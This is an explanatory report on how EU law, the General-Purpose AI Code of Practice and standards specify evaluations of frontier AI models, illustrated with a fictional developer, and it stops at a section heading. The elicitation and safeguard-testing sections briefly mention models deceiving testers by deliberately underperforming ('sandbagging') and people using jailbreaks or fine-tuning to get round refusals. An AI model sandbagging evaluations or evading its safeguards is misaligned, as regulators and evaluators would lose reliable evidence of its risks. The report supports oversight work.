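# How the EU Code of Practice, European standards and NIST guidance specify AI model evaluations, and whether the scores can be compared

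## What does EU law require, and which documents fill in the detail?

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how it affects the people who use it. Developers run such tests before they release a model. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers products ranging from toys to chatbots. One short part of it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can write, program and hold a conversation, to evaluate them. The Act gives very little detail on how to do this, so developers must turn to a voluntary code of practice, European technical standards where they exist, and guidance from outside the EU, such as that of NIST, the US standards agency. These documents differ considerably in legal force, and many accounts of them get the difference wrong.

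### What a test consists of

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks. Its staff create 40 tasks. Each task is a small, deliberately insecure computer system with a line of text hidden inside it, and the model solves the task by finding the text. A language model on its own only produces words, so the staff also write a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on the target machine, feeds back the output, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. The model solves 22 of the 40 tasks, a score of 55%. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, like this one.

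That 55% depends on the whole set-up as much as on the model. With 200 rounds or a better scaffold, the same model might well have found more. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report and lists the usual means: computing time per task, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning (a round of extra training) and the wording of the prompt. Some published results are "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. If a model has a 30% chance on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. So one evaluator can honestly report 30% and another 83% for the same model on the same task.

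The *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) of the EU's code defines model evaluation as "a range of methods used in assessing systemic risks of models". Not all of these methods produce a percentage score. They include red-teaming, in which experts attack a model and look for ways to make it do harm. They also include uplift trials, in which researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a dangerous task.

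### Which models the duty covers

The Act's term for these models is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model can enter the category in two ways under Article 51.

Most models enter this category because of the amount of computation used to train them. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its developer must then notify the Commission. In July 2025 CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of such models. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold after weighing the criteria in Annex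 XIII. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of the relevant articles, reproduces the recital that summarises these criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can access.

Training compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, but a developer knows the figure, at least roughly, before anyone has tested the model. The threshold determines only who has to run evaluations, not what counts as a good or bad result.

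### One sentence in Article 55

Under Article 55, the developer of a model in this category must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure against theft and tampering. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing (attempts to make the model fail or misbehave), which the developer must document.

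When the legislators adopted that sentence, there were plenty of benchmarks but no standardised protocols for it to refer to. In November 2024, three months after the Act entered into force, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) found that for the evaluations the Act mandates, "no standards exist to date to promote their quality or legitimacy". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) still described evaluation as a legal obligation "without stabilizing its technical meaning", and concluded that the burden of defining it had shifted to the developers.

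The requirements that protocols be standardised and that they reflect the state of the art can also conflict. A protocol becomes standard when many people agree on it and stop changing it, which usually takes years, while the state of the art in testing AI models changes within months. A developer that follows an agreed protocol may therefore be using outdated methods, but if it switches to the newest method, it may be the only company using it.

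The AI Act leaves out the detail partly because EU product safety laws usually do. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that these laws set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical side to other instruments, above all to standards. Another reason is that the rules on general-purpose models were written in haste. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. Lawmakers added one after the release of ChatGPT, and codes of practice entered the text only in the final closed negotiations, after France, Germany and Italy had objected in November 2023 to putting such models under "un-tested norms".

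### The documents that can fill the gap

The most important document today is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which is based on Article 56. Thirteen independent experts drafted it over four rounds of consultation, overseen by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers the Article 55 duties and contains the rules on evaluation. The Code is voluntary, but under Article 56 the Commission could have imposed common rules if the drafting had failed or the result had been inadequate.

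Harmonised standards have more legal weight. The Commission requests a standard from the European standardisation organisations, whose expert committees draft it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if it passes, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), from Springlex's online edition of the Act, gives anyone who follows a cited standard a presumption of conformity with the obligations it covers. The article expressly mentions general-purpose models, so a harmonised standard for evaluating them is legally possible. But the standards now in preparation concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control medical devices.

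If the standards bodies do not produce a standard, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. Under Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024), it can do this only if it has requested a standard on the matter and the request has failed, for instance because no organisation accepted it. The Commission's list of requested standards has nothing on testing general-purpose models, so it cannot yet use common specifications to tell developers how to carry out the evaluations in Article 55.

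NIST's guidance is voluntary in the United States and has no legal force in the EU, so a European regulator cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. Its AI Risk Management Framework treats testing, evaluation, verification and validation as work that continues throughout a system's life, and recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools. A developer can still cite the guidance as evidence of the state of the art, and since the Act leaves that term open, that argument may be somewhat persuasive.

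### Who has to prove what

Following the Code does not give a developer a "presumption of conformity", though many accounts get the benefits of following it wrong. CSET's July 2025 article, in most respects a careful summary, incorrectly stated that the Code offers this presumption and called it a strong reason to sign.

Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only compliance with European harmonised standards gives them a presumption of conformity, and only as far as those standards cover the obligation. Article 53(4) makes the same distinction for the documentation and copyright duties of all general-purpose developers, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The objectives at the start of the Code chapter published by the Commission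 state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Any remaining doubt should have ended in July 2026, when the European Parliament and the Council amended the Act. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same regulation removed a power that had confused matters, under which the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. Now the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. (The tidying-up is incomplete. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, and the recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, apparently in place of 55(2).)

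According to the European Commission's questions and answers on AI standards, a presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the product does not conform. A developer that follows the Code must still show that it complies, though the Code is a recognised way of doing so. The AI Office can accept that the developer carried out every measure in the Code and still ask whether its evaluations met Article 55.

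The Commission promises developers that sign the Code of Practice less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and nobody has yet published a worked example of these.

### Dates, fines and signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released from that date on must comply from the start, while developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever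 is higher, and notes that refusing a request for information is itself an offence. The duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the standards that would explain those duties were late. It left the timetable for evaluating the most capable models unchanged, which is a little odd because that duty has applied since 2025 and there was no standard to explain it.

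Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave the first count of signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller firms. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models fall under Article 55.

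Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the announcement on 31 July 2025. The Commission's page still shows the partial signature and notes that xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is still not listed, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Article 55 binds any of these companies that offers a model above the threshold in the EU, whether or not it has signed. The AI Office should therefore expect some developers' evaluations to follow the Code and others to follow the company's own method.

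### Scores or paperwork

Even signatories' results may not be comparable. The Code's second draft, of December 2024, attached "key performance indicators" to its measures. The chairs removed them from the next version, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), tightened the commitments on reporting, and told stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final text. These changes favoured procedural requirements (how a developer tests, who does the testing and what the developer records) over rules about which test to run or what score is too high.

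Under Article 53(5) of the Act, the Commission may set measurement methods so that developers produce "comparable and verifiable documentation", particularly of the computing power used in training and the energy a model consumes. Article 55 has no such clause for evaluation results.

Scores from two developers are comparable if the difference between them can be attributed to a difference between the models. Reproducibility is a weaker property, since it requires only that the same test under the same conditions gives consistent results. Suppose the developer that reported 55% on its 40 hacking tasks has a competitor that reports 70% on 60 tasks of its own, using a different scaffold and five attempts per task. Both may have fully followed the Code, and both results may be reproducible. Can the AI Office conclude from the two figures that the second model is more dangerous, or only that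 both companies ran evaluations?

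## What must a developer do when it evaluates a model under the Code of Practice?

We will call the developer with the 40 hacking tasks Larch and assume it has signed the Code. In January it begins training a new model, Larch 3, which it hopes to release in the EU in September. Both the company and the model are fictional. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a process that starts during training and continues after release. Larch has to test the model at several points, and the rules for early tests are much looser than those for tests just before release.

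### Lighter tests during training

Larch needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits the systemic risks of its models. It must approve the Framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Larch 3, and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

In the Framework, Larch specifies the "trigger points" at which it will run lighter tests. Under Measure 1.2, it can tie them to time, training compute, stages of development or the number of people with access to the model, among other things. Larch might run its hacking tasks after each fifth of the planned training compute, and again before its own engineers start working with the model.

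These tests need not meet the detailed requirements of Appendix 3. Larch can run the 40 tasks once each, automatically, with last year's scaffold and without involving anyone outside the company. If Larch 3 goes from solving 4 tasks to solving 15 between two trigger points, Larch should test more widely or in more depth, or start a full assessment early.

The Code doesn't set the number or spacing of trigger points. Larch only has to describe and justify its choice, and so does a competitor that tests at two points instead of six. This flexibility is defensible for an early-warning system, but it makes the test scores unsuitable for comparing companies.

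### The full assessment before release

At least once before the release, Larch must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

Every signatory's list includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Larch adds any others it finds in its own analysis. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One cyberattack scenario might be a criminal gang using Larch 3 to break into a hospital's network.

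To analyse a risk, Larch combines evaluations of Larch 3 with evidence that does not depend on that model, such as incident databases and the abilities of competing models. It then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Samwald and colleagues accept estimates in words as well as numbers, so Larch may call its cyber risk "moderate" while a competitor puts the probability of the same harm at 2–5%. An official could not calculate the difference between those two estimates.

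Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", to suit the model and the risk, and to cover the relevant modalities (such as text, images and sound). They must also include open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model and look for unexpected behaviour. The measure's examples of methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials. They also include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it, and "proxy evaluations", which stand in for tests on classified material.

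The examples include no particular benchmark. To evaluate cyber risk, Larch can use its own 40 tasks, someone else's 200, or an exercise with professional hackers, as long as it can defend the choice as state of the art.

### Who decides what is state of the art?

The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of the most capable models accept at the time as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate", used throughout the chapter, means suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risks, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer still.

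The starting point is therefore what a small group of companies accepts. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assume that only about 5 to 15 providers will fall under these obligations, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. If all of those providers settled on weak tests, any better test would go "beyond best practice".

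The forefront of research includes academic and government work, so a strong published method could still set the standard even if no company uses it. Larch also has to keep a record of why it chose the methods it relies on, and give the AI Office its reasons on request. But no one, including the AI Office, has to draw up a list of methods that qualify.

The chairs' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published on 19 December 2024, defined "state of the art" differently. An evaluation method qualified if the majority of AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. Benchmarks on which models already score close to the maximum did not count, and the AI Office could list other methods as insufficiently rigorous. It is not obvious how anyone would have established what most researchers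 think, but the definition at least left the judgement to people other than the developers.

### Rigour

Appendix 3 sets requirements for the evaluations in the full assessment. The first is "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. Larch's 55% score lacks internal validity if the solutions to six of its 40 tasks were in the training data. External validity means that the results are well enough calibrated to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Nobody is guarding Larch's target machines, whereas a hospital may have staff watching for intruders, so success in the test may not carry over to a hospital. Reproducibility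 means that other researchers can get consistent results using the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions.

Samwald and colleagues suggest many ways to demonstrate these qualities. Those for internal validity include large enough samples, statistical significance, keeping test data out of training, repeated runs under varied conditions and close inspection of what the model did. Those for external validity include documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. All these suggestions follow the words "may be shown by, e.g.", so none is compulsory. According to the glossary, the right way to demonstrate validity will also differ between risks and evaluation methods.

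If Larch's 40 tasks are a random sample of all tasks of this kind, the standard error of its 55% score is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40, or about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 40% to 70%. Halving the width of that interval would take 160 tasks. The Code gives no figure for a "large enough" sample and does not expressly require a margin of error with each score, though its second draft included a commitment to report the uncertainty of results.

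The Code is just as open about how a developer shows that its results are reproducible. Larch could have an independent team repeat the test, give the AI Office its data and code through a secure channel, or point to its use of public tools. The glossary lists these options without ranking them, though using public tools is much weaker evidence than a successful repeat.

### Drawing out what the model can do

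A test that draws out too little of a model's ability can do more harm than no test, because it produces a falsely reassuring score. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Larch must minimise the risk that its tests miss abilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"). The appendix suggests common methods, such as fine-tuning the model or giving it more computing time.

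Larch must at least test the model in the way it expects people to use it, with equivalent scaffolding or tools. If it plans to build Larch 3 into a coding product that lets the model work for 500 rounds, it will struggle to defend a hacking test that stops after 50. It must also take account of how customers already use similar models, if it knows this and cannot rule out that its own model will be used the same way.

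Larch must also match the elicitation capabilities of the people who might misuse the model in its risk scenarios, which Larch wrote itself. Modest elicitation is enough if the hospital gang consists of three amateurs with a laptop, but a team of professionals with money for computing time requires much more. A developer that assumes professionals will probably get a higher score than one that assumes amateurs, even if their models are equally capable.

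The Code is more specific about attackers in its rules on protecting models from theft. Its glossary describes "non-state external threats" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place. Appendix 3 has no comparable standard attacker. If it had included this one for cyber evaluations, all signatories would at least have assumed the same attacker.

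### Testing the safeguards

Larch will probably release the model with safeguards, such as training it to refuse hacking requests and a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Under Appendix 3.3, the more Larch's decision to release the model depends on these safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. If Larch 3 would be dangerous without the filter, Larch must find out what happens when people attack the filter with jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) or fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

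The company must consider how far the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective. In its Model Report, it must then compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks of the fully elicited model. This comparison helps a regulator because a low score can come from an incapable model or from a capable one that refuses, and a refusal may disappear once somebody finds the right prompt.

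### Staff, access, time and computing power

The evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Appendix 3.4 gives "indicative" qualifications: a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. A biologist with no machine-learning background could still contribute, because it is the team as a whole that needs both kinds of expertise.

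The team needs adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations (the internal values it computes), its logits (the raw scores it uses to choose each next word) and its written reasoning. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, often a "helpful-only" model that follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Testers who have only the public version may just be measuring its refusals. The team also needs information such as the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins), relevant training data and earlier results.

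The Code requires a developer to allow enough time to design, debug, run and analyse an evaluation competently. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, but they introduce this figure with the words "for example", so it is not a strict minimum. A developer that allows only 12 days has not automatically broken the Code, but it would need to explain why that was enough.

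The computing budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but the Code sets no figure. Engineers must also have time to look for software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the results. If crashes of the target machine caused 5 of Larch's 18 failures, repairing the machine could raise Larch's score from 55% to as much as 67.5%.

### Outside testers

Under Appendix 3.5, Larch must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must have adequate access, information, time and other resources. Larch may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their test runs without their permission.

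Larch needs no outside evaluator for a risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" on that risk than a model that has already been through the process. Appendix 2 sets the rules for this comparison. Larch is also exempt if it looks early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies the candidates it identifies, but still cannot appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must treat the lack of an outside test as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

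This second exemption is reasonable in a field with few testers, but it could also let a company avoid outside evaluation by offering poor terms that nobody accepts, because Appendix 3.5 does not specify what the company must offer. The company must still explain in its Model Report why no outside evaluator took part.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Once it has the results, Larch applies Measure 4.1. Its Framework must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four listed risks, mainly in terms of what a model can do. There must always be at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Framework also describes which safeguards each tier requires, so a model that reaches a high tier can still go on sale if the safeguards make the risk acceptable.

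Suppose Larch's next cyber tier is "can break into a mid-sized company's network without human help", and Larch decides that a model has reached it when it solves 70% of the 40 tasks. Larch 3 solved 55%. Before concluding that the model is below the tier, Larch must apply a safety margin for what it may have missed, including weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get round.

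With a 10-point margin, the cutoff is 60% and Larch 3 scores below it. With a 20-point margin, the cutoff is 50%, and Larch must treat the model as having reached the tier even though its score is the same. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. A competitor could use a different test, threshold and margin, so "below the tier" may mean something quite different in its report.

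If the risks are unacceptable, or seem likely to become so soon, Larch must act before going further, for example by holding the model back, restricting access or adding safeguards. It must then repeat the assessment. This constrains a company that applies its criteria honestly, but the Code lets the company choose those criteria, and requires it to justify why using them keeps the risks acceptable.

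### What goes into the Model Report

Larch gives the AI Office its evidence in a Safety and Security Model Report. Points (1)(e) and (1)(f) of Measure 7.3 contain the main rules on evaluations. The report must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- how Larch conducted the evaluations, and which tests and tasks they involved
- how it scored them
- how it elicited the model
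- how the scores compare with human baselines (where applicable), across versions of the model and across test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any particular run that materially informed its understanding of a risk

The list requires enough detail that an official who reads Larch's report should be able to tell whether a score came from one attempt or five, and whether the model had 50 rounds or 500. But the only comparisons it requires are with human performance and with other versions of Larch's own model. Larch doesn't have to compare its scores with those of a competitor's model.

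The official can't learn much about how well an evaluation worked from five samples. Suppose 10% of Larch's runs failed because of a software fault. With five random samples, the chance that the official sees none of the failed runs is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 30 samples, it falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it probably should do so routinely.

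Measure 7.7 requires Larch to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Larch can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers Larch to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, Larch must provide an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim version doesn't have to include the evaluation results, so a model can be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees a score.

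The public gets much less information. Under Measure 10.2, Larch publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level. Larch could meet this requirement with a paragraph on cyber risk that contains no score, and then only the AI Office could try to compare its results with other developers'.

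After the release, Larch must normally update the report at least every six months while Larch 3 is among its most capable models on the market. It must also update the report if it has reason to believe that its justification for release no longer holds, for example because better evaluation methods have appeared.

### What the rules fix

The table sorts the main requirements by what a developer has to produce in order to meet them.

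| Type of requirement | Examples |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation; at least one risk tier above the model; a report update every six months for the most capable models; at most 15 business days' delay for the full report |
| A number given only as an example | 20 business days for an evaluation; 20 business days for a public call for outside evaluators; three years' work experience |
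| A procedure | A full assessment before release; open-ended testing; elicitation that matches misusers and expected use; tests of safeguards under attack; outside evaluators, unless an exemption applies; disclosure of results and scoring |
| A justification | The choice of trigger points; the risk tiers; the safety margin as part of the case for release; the choice or absence of an outside evaluator |

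The AI Office can check a fixed number by counting, and a procedure by looking at records or asking the people involved. A justification takes more work to check, because an official has to decide whether an argument about, say, a 10-point safety margin is good enough, and needs the expertise to disagree with the company that wrote it. None of the fixed numbers concerns a score, and most of what makes Larch's result differ from a competitor's depends on such justifications.

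### The indicators that disappeared

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set many more numerical targets than the final Code. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for key performance indicators in codes of practice "as appropriate", and the draft included some that the chairs later dropped. For the highest risk tier in a Model Report, 80% of the evaluations should be state of the art and 50% should have been reproduced. Across the whole report, 75% of the evaluations should show high internal and external validity, and all of them should come with a statement of uncertainty.

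Another indicator was that, for the highest tiers, the engineering hours a developer spent on elicitation should average 75% of those spent on its largest internal project outside safety.

These indicators would not have given the AI Office comparable scores either, because they measured the share of a company's evaluations that met some quality standard, regardless of how the models scored. A company could also have raised its percentages by leaving weaker evaluations out of the report, which might have made the evidence worse.

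The second draft of the Code had a fourth element of rigour, "portability", meaning that other researchers could easily implement and assess an evaluation. Developers were to keep their tests as independent of any particular model as possible, and larger companies had a target of making 25% of them fully portable. Reproducibility allows an outsider to repeat Larch's test on Larch 3, but portability would also have helped them run it on a competitor's model and compare the two. The idea was abandoned, and the term does not appear in the final glossary.

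In December 2024 the chairs expected the final Code to be more detailed, "especially for the KPIs". By 11 March 2025 they had changed their approach. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives little explanation for the change beyond the tighter reporting commitments, though its opening pages also mention streamlining and simplifying the text. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) adds that the chairs saw a need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology evolves.

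The chairs' drafting principles also warned against unnecessary proxy metrics and measures that companies could circumvent. That would be a good argument against percentage targets, but it cannot by itself explain why the indicators were dropped, because the second draft contained both the warning and the indicators. Slaughter and May, a law firm writing about the copyright rules, noted that some of the indicators had moved into the main text of the measures.

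Companies had lobbied against the second draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. Two entries in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026) and *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), show that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025. The objection was reasonable, because if Larch built a tool that did the elicitation work of ten engineers, its results would improve while its percentage of engineering hours fell. The objection does not apply to the target that every evaluation should come with a statement of uncertainty.

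In a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, several model developers, not named in the paper, argued that the draft's commitments, measures and indicators risked restricting the development of emerging best practices. They called deeper access for outside evaluators a "red line" and wanted external assessment to be optional. They also proposed replacing the description of all tests and results in a model's technical documentation with a general statement about any testing done.

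They got only part of this in the final text, which no longer includes the percentages and makes deeper access depend on what is "appropriate". But outside evaluation is still compulsory unless an exemption applies, and the AI Office receives all relevant results.

Critics said the companies had more influence over the drafting than other participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. Euronews (2025) reported that the same campaign group and its partner LobbyControl had concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The companies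 may have got the indicators removed, and the timing is consistent with that, but none of this proves it. The chairs may simply have found the percentages unworkable.

WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, raised an objection closer to the problem of comparing results. It wanted the final text to include a standardised risk assessment framework that was not left to individual providers' discretion. Industry thought that even the third draft left too little discretion. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper, described parts of the draft as "overly complex" and inflexible.

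When the final Code came out in July 2025, its chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology changes. They also wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The European Commission says the signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. The taskforce would be a natural place for them to agree on common tests, though the Code doesn't require them to.

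## Where does the Code need two scores to be comparable, and can that comparison be made?

Some of the Code's rules work only if somebody can compare two models, though the Code doesn't require developers to compare their scores with competitors'. A developer may skip certain duties if its new model scores no higher than an older one. It may skip the Code's security measures if anyone can download a more capable model. Each developer must also define "measurable" risk tiers, but developers don't have to agree on how to measure them. Comparisons are much harder across companies than within one. A careful company can compare two of its own models, though the Code doesn't specify how small the gap between their scores has to be.

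### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for properties that people often confuse when they discuss AI tests. The standard definitions are in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012).

A measurement is repeatable if the same people get close results with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place, over a short time. Suppose Larch's staff run their 40 hacking tasks on Monday and again on Thursday, and the model solves 22 the first time and 20 the second. The results differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for evaluation statistics, points out that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models.

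Reproducibility concerns measurements repeated by other people. Larch sends its tasks, code and settings to a university laboratory, which runs them on its own computers and finds that the model solves 23 tasks. For JCGM, a reproducibility check involves different places, operators and measuring systems, and the procedure may differ too. The Code's definition is narrower because it requires the same data, code and conditions. If the laboratory wrote its own scaffold and the model then solved 30 tasks, Larch's result would still be reproducible in the Code's sense.

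Both checks concern one test of one model, whereas comparability concerns two results, such as Larch's 55% on its own 40 tasks and a competitor's 70% on 60 tasks of its own. In metrology, two results are comparable if each can be traced to the same reference through a documented chain of calibrations. For example, the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable because both can be traced to the metre. The reference can also be a measurement procedure, which is more realistic for AI tests.

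Larch's percentage and its competitor's have no such reference in common. The laboratory could reproduce both results exactly and still not know which model was better at hacking. The Code's definition of reproducibility therefore covers Larch's staff repeating the test and the laboratory rerunning it, but not comparing the two companies' scores.

The AI Office, too, needs to know how large the errors are, even with a shared reference, before it can read a gap between two scores as a gap between two models. Two people measuring the same object in metres can get different lengths because one has a bent ruler.

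### What "similarly safe" status brings

Appendix 2 of the Code relies on such a comparison. Suppose Larch 3 has passed its full assessment and is on sale, and Larch now wants to release Larch 4, which it trained from scratch to be cheaper to run and does not expect to be more capable. If Larch 4 counts as a "similarly safe or safer model", several duties no longer apply.

For any risk on which Larch 4 has this status, Larch does not need an outside evaluation before release and does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. If the status covers every systemic risk Larch has identified, Larch can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months. It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model.

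These are substantial savings, although Larch must still assess the risks, run its own evaluations and explain in its Model Report why Larch 4 qualifies. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the provision on safer models as "a pretty broad ranging clause" and gives it as one reason why the Code concentrates on the frontier. That focus is sensible because outside testers are scarce, and their time is better spent on a model that can do something new.

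However, a wrong comparison also removes a check that might have exposed the mistake. If Larch tested Larch 4 badly and got a low score, an outside evaluator might have noticed, but the low score lets Larch go without one.

### Which model can serve as the reference

Larch 4 needs a "safe reference model" for comparison. A model can serve as one if it went on the market before the Code chapter was published in July 2025, or if it has completed the full assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A model from before July 2025 can therefore qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment.

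The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume that a developer has this visibility into its own models. They assume it for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training). Larch can't see the parameters of a competitor's closed model. It can download those of an open model, but may still lack information about the training data and safeguards.

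In practice, Appendix 2 mostly compares a company's models with each other. This makes the measurement easier, because one team can test both models on the same tasks with the same software and inspect every run. But the status then means something different at each company. Suppose Larch's reference model scores 62% on a set of hacking tasks and a competitor's scores 80%. The competitor's next model might get the relief at 79%, while Larch's next model would probably not get it at 70%.

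The score of a company's reference model could also rise gradually. The appendix doesn't state whether Larch 4, once it has similarly safe status, could become the reference for Larch 5. If it could, and each release scored 2 points more than the last, five releases would add 10 points without any single increase looking important. The AI Office could object that there were reasonable grounds to doubt the reference, but it would have to notice the trend first.

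If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped. In the meantime, the newer model can stay on sale with the reduced checks.

### The test that Larch 4 must pass

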